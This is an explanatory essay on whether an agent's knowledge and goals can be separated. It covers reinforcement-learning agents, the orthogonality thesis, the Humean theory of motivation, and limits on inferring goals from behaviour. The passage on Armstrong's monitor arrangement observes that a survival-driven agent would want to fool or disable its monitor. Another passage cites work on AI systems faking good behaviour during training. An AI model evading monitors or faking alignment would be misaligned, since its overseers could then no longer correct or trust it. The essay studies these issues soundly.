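# Separable World Models and Objectives versus Entangled End-to-End Policies

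## What it means to separate knowledge from aims

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation and takes actions that help determine the situation it faces next. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots, and language models that book flights. To act well, an agent needs an objective and some way of predicting what its actions will do. Designers can build these as separate components, with a world model that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts and another component that holds the objective. They can then change the objective without changing the predictions. Or designers can train a single neural network end to end, from observations straight to actions, without assigning knowledge and objectives to separate parts. Whatever the network has learned about the world and whatever it pursues then share the same weights (the numbers that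 training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs).

How far anyone can separate a system's knowledge from its aims once they are entangled is partly an engineering question, since people who want to check or correct those aims would like to know where to look. It is also a version of an old philosophical question, whether beliefs and desires are different things.

### States, rewards and values

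Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial, error and reward. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines using five components. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions, where a state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s)$ gives the reward for arriving in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

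In a very small example world, an agent begins in a start state and can go left to room A or right to room B, where the episode ends. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B. The layout of the rooms is the transition function, and the two scores make up the reward function.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's mapping from situations to actions, and "always go left" is one. The value function predicts the total discounted reward that a policy will collect from a given state onwards. It is easy to confuse with the reward function. The start state earns no reward at all, but its value is 1 for an agent that goes left and 0 for an agent that goes right. In general, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

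$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent expects on its next arrival, plus the discounted value of wherever it arrives. The right-hand side of the equation combines the policy, the transitions and the rewards into a single number. If we add a corridor in front of the start state and set $\gamma$ to 0.9, the spot two steps before the start has a value of 0.81. That value depends on the score in room A, the length of the corridor and the agent's habit of turning left at the end, but no one can tell from 0.81 alone how much each contributed.

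### A planner and an agent that stores values

A model-based agent chooses its actions by consulting an explicit world model. Planning means using the model to work out the consequences of possible actions before taking any of them. In the two-room world, left leads to A, which scores 1, and right leads to B, which scores 0, so the planner goes left.

A model-free agent has no explicit world model in its design. Training shapes its actions or its values directly. One common kind keeps an action value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, a prediction of the total reward that will follow, and picks the action with the highest number. In the classic method, Q-learning, the agent acts, sees what happens, and nudges the stored number towards what it found:

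$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After enough tries in both rooms, the agent has stored 1 for left and 0 for right, and it goes left too, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart by watching them.

Suppose the reward in room B now rises to 2. Someone has to give the planner the new reward function, or the planner has to look into room B once, but its model of the layout stays the same. It then runs the same calculation and goes right on its next move. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda for training agents on learned models of what people want, lists this among the advantages of model-based agents, which can use their model to update their value estimates when the reward changes, without any new interaction with the environment.

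The other agent still has its stored values of 1 and 0, so it still goes left. If it always takes the action with the highest value, it will keep collecting 1 and never find the 2. Suppose instead that it explores occasionally, with a learning rate of one half. Its first visit to B raises the stored 0 to 1, which only ties with left. The second raises it to 1.5, and the agent switches. Two visits are enough here, but a larger world can require many more. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, a local change in the environment typically requires only a local change in a model, while stored values depend on what happens far away and need correcting throughout. In the corridor, for example, every stored value on the way to the start is now wrong.

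People still build agents that store values because planning with a model can take too much computation. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so simulating enough of them soon becomes infeasible, and more sophisticated planning methods still struggle when there are very many states. In the simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), model-free agents usually need more experience, while model-based agents need more computation when they make a decision. The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* adds that an agent ready for any goal also has to learn and store information that is useless for its current one.

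Some designs separate knowledge from aims only partly. The successor representation stores, for each choice, how often the agent can expect to visit every state afterwards under its current policy, with later visits discounted. Multiplying those expected visits by the rewards and summing gives the value of each choice, so the rewards can change without the agent relearning the visits. But the expected visits still depend on the old policy. Suppose B opens onto two further rooms, C and D, and the agent has always turned towards C. If D becomes valuable, the stored prediction for "right" includes C but not D, so the agent stays away. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a simulated agent that fails this way, missing a large reward in a corner that its old policy seldom reached.

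Animals are also mixed cases. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson ran a version of the two-room test on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away, fed some of the rats pellets and made them ill afterwards. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had been made ill pressed it less than the others from the start, although none of them had ever felt sick after pressing a lever. Adams repeated the test in 1982 with rats that had made 500 rewarded presses instead of 100, and they kept pressing almost regardless of the illness. So the same test can give opposite results for the same kind of animal, depending on how much training it has had.

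### Three senses of "separable"

People who call an agent's goals separable from its knowledge may mean any of three things, and the two-room world is enough to show that the three are not equivalent.

They may mean that the agent has *separate parts*, one for knowledge and one for the objective. The planner is built this way. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", and calls it clean goal-directedness. He contrasts it with a messy kind, a tangle of local habits, impulses and rules of thumb in which goals are hard to distinguish from beliefs and skills. Carlsmith treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans probably somewhere in the middle.

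They may mean that the agent has a *replaceable objective*: when someone changes the objective, the agent's behaviour adjusts correctly without the agent relearning the world. The planner passes here too, but only because its model covers both rooms. A planner that learned its model while only A gave any reward might never have recorded where "right" leads. Its parts would be as separate as before, but given the new scores it would still go left, because nothing in its model would connect "right" with the 2. This is plausible in practice. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that an agent trained only on reward tends to learn whatever is relevant to that reward and lose the rest. The same worry applies to MuZero, a game-playing planner whose model is shaped by its reward.

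An agent can also switch objectives without having separate parts for knowledge and aims. One example is a table with two entries: go left if asked for room A, and go right if asked for room B. It has no model and does no planning, yet its behaviour switches as soon as the request changes. The request is separate from the table, but the table contains no map of the rooms apart from the instructions for reaching them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the video game *Frostbite* could take up a new goal with little or no extra learning, and finds it hard to imagine how, unless the player plans with a model that combines freely with new reward functions. That inference is reasonable for a person given a goal nobody has proposed before, but much weaker for a network trained on a great many requests, since the network may have learned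 something closer to the table.

Last, they may mean that knowledge or objective is *recoverable*, meaning that someone can compute it from the whole agent even if no single part holds it. In the earlier example, the agent stores the values 1 for left and 0 for right. An observer who knows the layout can work out the rewards, and one who knows the rewards can work out the layout, because an action's value in this world is the score of the room it leads to. An observer who knows neither can't work out either one, because the agent would store the same two values if left led to B and right to A, and B scored 1 and A scored 0. The objective is therefore recoverable given the knowledge, and vice versa, even though the agent has neither separate parts nor a replaceable objective.

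"Entangled" is the opposite of "separable" and is ambiguous in the same way. The stored-value agent is entangled in its parts and in how it responds to a new reward. Whether it is also entangled in the sense of recoverability depends on what the observer already knows.

### Two claims from philosophy

The orthogonality thesis, as formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not remain intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are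 possible, and it does not imply that it would be easy to build a highly intelligent agent with a chosen goal. It also does not imply that a single agent could take up any goal at any moment. *Orthogonality is expensive* calls this much stronger property orthogonality at runtime, and it amounts to having a replaceable objective with no limit on the replacements.

The Humean theory of motivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) presents it, holds that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. A person may believe that an antibiotic will cure an infection and feel no pull towards taking it, unless they also want to be cured (or judge that they ought to be). Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger version, in which reasoning can produce a new desire only if its premises already include one. Much of the case for distinguishing beliefs from desires rests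 on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary facts count against it, while a desire is for the world to match it and can survive any number of contrary facts. Prominent opponents of the theory, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself or give rise to the desire that does.

Some of these opponents need a single state that is both a belief and a desire, with both directions of fit. The philosopher J. E. J. Altham is usually credited with the word for it, *besire*. Michael Smith, a leading Humean, objects that such a state would be incoherent because, faced with evidence against its content, it would have to fade as beliefs do and persist as desires do. He also argues that any apparent besire can be separated into a belief and a desire. *A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope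 as a counterexample. Hope outlasts strong evidence against it, as a desire would, but gives way when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief would. It also seems to be more than a belief plus a desire. Vera and Alex both hold lottery tickets, think a win is possible but unlikely, and would like to win, yet only Alex hopes to. A Humean could reply that Alex simply dwells on the prospect more, which is a habit of attention rather than a third kind of state. The example at least shows that separating a state into a belief and a desire is harder than the slogan suggests.

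The planner in the two-room world fits the Humean account, with its model as belief and its reward function as desire. Stored action values are harder to classify. The 1 beside "left" resembles a belief because every surprise corrects it, and a desire because it moves the agent to act, so it looks much like a besire. A Humean can reply that the number is only a belief about future reward, and that the desire lies in the rule of always taking the action with the highest number. This reply works, but it has the awkward implication that an agent trained to reach A and one trained to reach B have the same desire, for reward, and that everything distinguishing their goals is belief.

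### What different kinds of evidence can test

We can use four kinds of evidence to study these questions in a trained network with millions or billions of weights, where reading two numbers off a table can't settle them.

Theorems mostly address recoverability. They can show what an agent's behaviour does or does not determine about its rewards, or what anyone could in principle extract from a sufficiently competent agent, but only under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Experiments that replace the objective, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats, test replaceability directly, but they do not show how the agent adapts to the new objective.

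Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has separate parts. They often start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be recovered, but not that the network uses it. Showing that takes a fuller reverse engineering of how the network gets from observation to action. Researchers can go further by editing a trained agent's activations or weights to try to change its goal, which tests whether what they found drives behaviour. Even a successful edit may not reveal whether the agent's aim or its knowledge has changed. Changing the stored 1 for "left" to −1 makes the agent in the two-room world go right, but it would also go right if room A had become unpleasant or if the left-hand door now led somewhere worse.

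## Does the orthogonality thesis depend on separable goals?

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. This seems obvious for the planner in the two-room world, which would pursue a different goal just as competently if it were given a different reward function. It is less clear why the thesis should hold for a trained network that has no reward function inside it to replace, as may be the case. Whether the thesis depends on separable goals depends on which arguments for it assume a replaceable goal.

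### The arguments of Bostrom and Armstrong

Bostrom uses the Humean theory, which holds that beliefs never motivate without a desire, to answer one objection to the orthogonality thesis. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is right, that would necessarily motivate it. He doesn't rest the thesis on this theory, though, and gives three ways the thesis could survive if the theory is wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has no clear counterpart to belief or desire, and still get it to pursue any given goal.

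That last possibility matters most here, because a system with no counterpart to desire has no desire component to swap. Bostrom offers it only as a possibility, without an example. His one remark about internal structure is that an agent may not really "have" a set of motivations unless they are functionally integrated with its decision-making. For example, a goal written in a file that the agent never opens isn't its goal. This requires goals to be connected to the rest of the agent, but leaves open whether they form a separate component.

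Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, with much the same exceptions as Bostrom. He declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely in any "dynamical sense", so an agent that can never change its goal is consistent with his thesis. His test for having a goal is also behavioural. If a system starts from very different positions and still ends up making ice cream, he counts ice cream among its goals, whatever happens inside it.

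Armstrong starts with an agent whose programmers give it a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how strongly the agent should prefer them). The orthogonality thesis is trivially true for this agent, since the programmers could have written a different function. He then drops the assumption that the agent has a programmed utility function, because neural networks and humans don't work that way.

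His replacement is a thought experiment in which a designer with unlimited computing power tries to create an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no highly capable agent could have goal G has to say that this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail, and that no course of training or evolution would ever produce such an agent. The argument doesn't require the agent to have separate parts, because the designer could make a new, thoroughly entangled agent for every G. It mostly shows how much a critic has to deny, so it isn't a proof, but it is hard to see why all those efforts should fail for a goal like making paperclips.

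Some of Armstrong's other arguments do rely on separating competence from aims. One starts from a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost any task without becoming more or less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting the person and the threat into one system, as a capable agent that wants above all to survive and a simple monitor that punishes it whenever a chosen goal is not being met. Changing the monitor's goal changes what the whole system works towards but not what the agent most wants, so the objective is replaceable and added from outside. The arrangement is also fragile, because an agent that only wants to survive has a strong reason to fool or disable the monitor.

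Another of Armstrong's arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what would follow from each action and then pick the best one, the pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong finds it implausible that a general skill like prediction would be available only to agents with particular goals and would vanish if those goals changed. This is less implausible than he suggests for a single entangled agent, since an agent that stores action values loses much of its competence when its reward changes. But his argument requires only that one Oracle be workable, not that every superintelligence be convertible into one.

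Entanglement is a stronger objection to a claim about which agents people will manage to build. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligences that humans design. They might all converge on a small set of goals, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He admits that his case against the second possibility is weaker. A training process that mixes goals with skills could well produce some combinations of the two easily and others never, without driving every system towards the same goal.

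In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue against the dynamic reading that Armstrong sets aside. An advanced AI might rewrite its own utility function to become a better bargainer, for example by making its promises credible or by making itself pointless to blackmail. Because its intelligence would influence the changes, its goals and its intelligence would not be independent. Bostrom had already noted that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. The argument shows that some goals may not last in a competitive world, but agents could still have them to begin with. It also works best for agents with separable goals, because others have to be able to observe the AI's utility function at least partly, and the AI has to be able to change it without damaging the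 rest of its knowledge.

### What a replaceable goal costs

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could construct an advanced AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Design orthogonality can easily exist without runtime orthogonality. Suppose one stored-value agent is trained to reach room A and another to reach room B. Neither can switch goals, but together they show that an agent in that world can have either goal.

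Millidge's own claim is that full separation is inefficient at runtime, partly because the agent has to keep information that only some other goal would need, and the space of possible goals is enormous. The agent also can't specialise its methods to exploit the structure of one problem. And it can't save computation by solving a recurring task once and storing the answer as a habit, since the habit may be wrong for the next goal.

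In a building with 20 rooms and up to four doors in each, an agent that only ever needs to reach the kitchen can store one instruction per room, or 20 entries. A map that records where every door leads takes up to 80 entries, and the agent still has to plan a route each time it uses the map. The extra storage and planning are unnecessary for a single goal. But storing separate instructions for every possible destination takes 400 entries, and the map is already smaller once the agent has five destinations. So whether separation is efficient depends on how many goals the agent will face. Millidge's argument is strongest for goals that have nothing to do with routes, such as finding the warmest room, because they require information that isn't on the map, and no agent can store what it would need for every possible goal.

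He concludes that full separation lies at one end of a trade-off curve, and that both humans and deep learning systems fall somewhere along it. How steep the curve is would help determine whether the future has a few very general systems or many specialised ones.

Several readers replied in the comments that this does not affect the orthogonality thesis. One argued that the thesis is that intelligence and goals need not go together, which is compatible with their often doing so in practice. Another had always taken orthogonality in design to be the core of the thesis. Millidge accepted the point and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject. A third reader suggested that large models trained on broad data have a limited kind of runtime orthogonality, because they can pursue roughly any goal that a human might plausibly have. This fits the building example,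 since a map is useful to a system that has to serve millions of people with different requests.

The readers are right about the thesis as Bostrom and Armstrong state it. But Millidge's argument still matters to anyone trying to correct a finished system, because that person is working with one particular agent rather than the space of possible agents.

### Goals mixed with skills

Carlsmith thinks that his picture of a goal slot attached to a goal-pursuing engine is partly right about people. People can usually work out how to do a new task from a description, often well enough on the first try. He expects AI systems that match humans across many tasks to have a similar reusable ability. But people also rely on habits and trained instincts. A bond trader with the right instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would mislead them in cryptocurrency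 trading. Pressure to handle varied situations favours explicit reasoning about goals, while pressure to act quickly in a familiar setting favours instincts.

His example of the cost compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals more gently and be distracted by what he sees. Bob has adopted the goal of doing the job well but can't bring all his abilities to it. So objectives can be replaceable to different degrees, and an agent can pursue a newly adopted goal less well than an agent that had it all along.

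Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, makes many small adjustments to the weights. If a network has a goal slot, a small adjustment might change its contents and redirect all the network's skill at once. In a messier network, a new goal may require widespread changes to habits and patterns of attention, and it wouldn't immediately benefit from the network's existing skills. Carlsmith doesn't find this especially reassuring, since humans are messy too and are capable of seeking power.

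Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that there is a clean line between representations of goals and representations of beliefs. In humans, he suggests, having a goal often looks much like having a deep-rooted belief that achieving it would be good, where "good" is a fuzzy notion that people rarely examine. He therefore expects that whatever pressure simplifies a system's concepts as it becomes more intelligent will also simplify its goals. One critic replied that a goal is different in kind from a description of the world, so better concepts should only let the system state the same goal more precisely. Another pointed out that a dog's goals are more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. Ngo is predicting what is likely, and he agrees that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible.

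### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the broadest case against a clean split in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She targets a strong form of orthogonality due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. On the strong form, an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty or complication beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. Taylor takes this to imply that the length of the shortest program for such an agent, $K$, is roughly a sum:

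$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant}$$

A planner with separate parts fits the equation well, because the same planner can be combined with a description of any goal. Taylor objects that goals and intelligence can share material. If an agent already thinks in terms of some mathematical structure, a goal about that structure takes little extra description, so some combinations of intelligence and goal are simpler, and presumably more likely, than others. This counts against the equation, but less clearly against the strong form itself, which says that unusual combinations involve no extra difficulty and doesn't obviously rule out some convenient ones being easier.

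Taylor also rejects diagonality, her name for the opposite extreme, in which goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks agents have oblique components, which change as the agent becomes more intelligent but don't all converge to the same point. On this view, agents don't divide into beliefs that converge with greater intelligence and values that stay independent of it.

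One of her arguments is that a change in an agent's probabilities can be offset by a change in its utilities. Suppose an agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$, where $P(w)$ is its probability for world $w$ and $U(a,w)$ is the value it places on taking action $a$ in that world. If we double the probability of every world in which it rains, halve every utility in those worlds, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent ranks its actions exactly as before, because the doubling and halving cancel.

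For example, suppose rain and sun are equally likely, carrying an umbrella is worth 4 in the rain and −1 in the sun, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Carrying it has an expected utility of 1.5. After the change, the chance of rain is two thirds and carrying the umbrella is worth only 2 in the rain, so carrying it has an expected utility of 1. Both agents carry the umbrella. Choices alone therefore don't determine how much of an agent's behavior comes from its beliefs and how much from its values. Several theorems make this limit precise.

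But a planner with perfectly separate parts has the same property, so this doesn't show that belief and value are mixed together inside the agent. If someone can read the planner's forecasts, the two versions are also easy to distinguish. One predicts rain on half the days and the other on two thirds, and comparing the forecasts with the actual weather will eventually show which is wrong.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is better. People usually state a goal in terms of some ontology, a theory of what exists. A more intelligent agent tends to adopt a better theory, and then has to translate the goal into it. She compares this to discovering that a house has more rooms than your floor plan shows, and that they connect differently, so you can't match the old plan to the new one without distorting something. Translation would be straightforward if the new theory only added detail,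 but she points out that this mostly hasn't been the case in the history of physics. An agent told to protect a person's identity would have to choose how to translate that goal if it came to think that identity was a pattern of computation and not a particular body.

It isn't clear how often this happens, since a goal can survive a change in ontology. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still wants somewhere to put the plates. A reader also suggested that there might be a general method for translating goals from one ontology to another, and that the failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor replies that any rule for choosing the least distorting translation would itself be a preference, which rationality doesn't determine. That seems right to me, but an agent could have that preference from the start, as part of its goal.

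Another reader argued that the weak thesis survives all this, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still reach any coherent goal stated in an ontology close to reality. Taylor doesn't really dispute this, since her own rough argument against diagonality is that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. She and her critics disagree more about how strongly intelligence influences goals. Taylor guessed that the two are about 3 degrees apart, so that goals nearly follow intelligence, while one reader guessed 60. Taylor admits that she doesn't know exactly what her number measures. They also disagree about the practical implications. One critic thinks that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever so long as superintelligences don't all converge on the same values. Taylor thinks that human values in their present form can't survive the translation,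 which leaves less to align AI with.

### Shared circuitry and the Humean theory

The Humean theory holds that belief and desire are distinct. If this means that they differ in structure, the theory predicts two kinds of component, and a network that used the same weights for both would be a counterexample. If it means that they differ in function, one component may perform both functions, and such a network would be consistent with the theory.

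The main modern argument for the theory is functional. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues that having a motivating reason means having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that being in such a state is desiring. He tests for direction of fit by considering what happens when someone perceives that *p* is false. A belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose them to make *p* true. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, for Smith, a desire's functional role is just a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes the Humean as insisting on a separate desire, which here means a separate state. Nothing in Smith's account requires that state to have its own location in the brain.

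The same lecture notes warn that if anything that gets someone to act counts as a desire, or as the broader "pro-attitude" that Smith falls back on to cover hopes and wishes, then every action has a desire behind it by definition. Findings from neuroscience or AI research could not refute such a theory, because it makes no predictions about either.

The philosophers Sobel and Copp raise another problem with Smith's test, in which the perception that *p* is false is supposed to drive out the belief that *p*. If that perception must already be a belief, the test uses belief to define belief. Applying the test to a neural network raises a practical version of this problem, because researchers must identify which internal state is the network's perception that *p* is false before they can classify any other state.

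Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the functional approach to AI. He wants researchers to be able to read off a system's attitudes to propositions, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. He thinks the link between these attitudes and action is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers says this doesn't require an architecture in which belief and desire play fundamental roles, so a network can have both without being designed around them. He notes a classic dissent by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, which takes the structural reading in its most demanding form. They argued that if human memory stores every fact across the same set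 of connections, the discrete beliefs that everyday psychology describes don't exist.

I think the functional reading is better, and an example from Chalmers helps to show why. He says a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70. Suppose a digital thermostat stores the sum of these numbers, 130, in one memory cell and the target minus the temperature, 10, in another. Both cells change if the target is raised to 75, and both change again if the room warms to 65. Neither cell belongs to the temperature or to the target, so the device has no separate parts in the relevant sense. But half the sum of the two cells is still the target, and half their difference is still the temperature. Each of these can vary without the other, and each plays its own role. Shared storage of this kind is therefore compatible with the Humean view.

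If we remove the cell that holds the sum, the device still works, because it only has to heat the room while the remaining number is above zero. But we can no longer recover the temperature or the target, only something like "ten degrees too cold". The remaining number looks much more like a besire, because it tracks the facts, falling as the room warms, and also drives the heater.

By Smith's test, the state that controls the heater behaves like both a belief and a desire. As a belief that the room is ten degrees below target, it gives way when the facts change. It also acts as a desire for the room to be on target, since it persists while the room is cold and keeps the heater running. These roles are compatible because they concern different propositions. This somewhat weakens Smith's objection that besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, are incoherent. The same state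 could be both a belief that giving to charity is right and a desire to give.

It remains in dispute whether a state that both represents the world and motivates action could do the first without the second. The thermostat's cell can, because if the wire to the heater is cut, it still registers how cold the room is without causing any action. An opponent of Hume needs a belief for which this is impossible, so that anyone who lost the motivation would also lose the belief. That is a much stronger claim than that some brain or network uses one state for both jobs. A circuit diagram can't establish it, because the diagram shows only how one system is wired, and the claim is about every possible believer.

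Removing connections in a real network won't easily settle whether a moral belief can exist without motivation either. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss a proposal that an internal state of a language model counts as a belief if it is generally accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, appears across different subjects and guides what the model does. They point out that a state could meet similar conditions while being only an acceptance, something the system treats as good enough to act on without believing it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see which one the state tracks. A supposed moral belief that had stopped motivating the system would be similarly hard to classify. A Humean would call it a belief without a desire, while an opponent would say that the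 system no longer really understood the moral claim.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty that full understanding requires.

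## What behaviour alone reveals about goals and knowledge

As the umbrella example showed, an agent's choices can leave open how much of its behaviour comes from its beliefs and how much from its values. An observer who can't look inside the agent needs further information or assumptions to tell. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy, a goal or a world model can each be derived from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do, derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper adds the third derivation, which recovers a world model from a policy and its goals.

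In the two-room world, an observer who could read the agent's stored values needed only the layout to work out the rewards, or the rewards to work out the layout. An observer who only sees the agent go left learns less. If they know the layout, they can infer that room A's reward is at least as high as room B's. If they know the rewards, they can infer that the left door is at least as good a route to room A as the right door. Both inferences give only a comparison, and both assume that the agent is good at getting rewards.

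More observations can make the comparisons numerical. Inverse reinforcement learning requires observing the agent in many environments, and the method of Richens and colleagues requires observing it pursue many goals. But if the agent may be incompetent, observing it for longer doesn't help.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer that knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so it would learn nothing from watching further. The observer doesn't know how well the agent pursues its goals. People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, and these errors are systematic, so they don't average out.

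Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split the agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's mistakes and biases. This is broader than the planner in the two-room world. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$, and the observer must find the right pair.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$, whatever $R$ is. An agent that always goes left might therefore value room A at 1, or at −1, or not care about rooms at all. (The theorem also has a second half, that any planner capable of producing $\pi$ does so for some reward function, which is true by definition.)

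The obvious response is that a planner that ignores its reward function is absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer a more natural explanation. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. But some of the absurd explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy, with rewards that may depend on the action as well as the state:

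| Pair | How it works | An agent that always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | The planner outputs $\pi$ regardless, and every reward is 0 | It wants nothing and goes left by reflex |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ gives 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else | It wants to go left for its own sake and is perfectly rational |
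| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and doing what $\pi$ does earns −1 | It hates going left and always does what it hates most |

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length $K$ from Taylor's equation. Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the true one. A program for the pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. A program for the policy, in turn, becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a few more instructions. For the pair that wants nothing, this gives

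$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra instructions. The same argument works for the other two. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, give or take a few lines of code.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of its reward function and then applies $p$. The two sign flips in $(-p,-R)$ cancel, so it produces the same policy as $(p,R)$ and is hardly more complex. For example, a person who wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds behaves exactly like one who wants to be ill and consistently acts against that goal.

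Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and support it mainly with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of what these people want has to specify how much of each price was a mistake and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, but the policy contains only what they would pay. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and even one person's judgement can change between occasions, so the reasonable explanation seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

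The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has a very short name. It also has a partial reply. The shortest program that plays exactly like a chess engine probably contains a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions, because listing a move for every position would take far more space. The degenerate pairs are built from that same program, so someone who found the program might recognise the scoring rule as the engine's goal, even though the formal decomposition assigns the goal elsewhere. This reply is most promising for agents that already have separate parts. The shortest program for an entangled policy may not contain anything that looks like a scoring rule, and even in the chess engine, maximising a score is equivalent to minimising its negative.

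An observer who acts on a wrong guess about an agent's reward function can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if the reward function could be anything, no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below half the worst possible loss. Suppose the observer has to send the agent to room A or room B, and each room's score could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2, when the chosen room scores −1 and the other scores 1. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and nothing in the agent's behaviour lets the observer guarantee a lower one.

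Yet people infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A machine that infers human goals would need similar ones.

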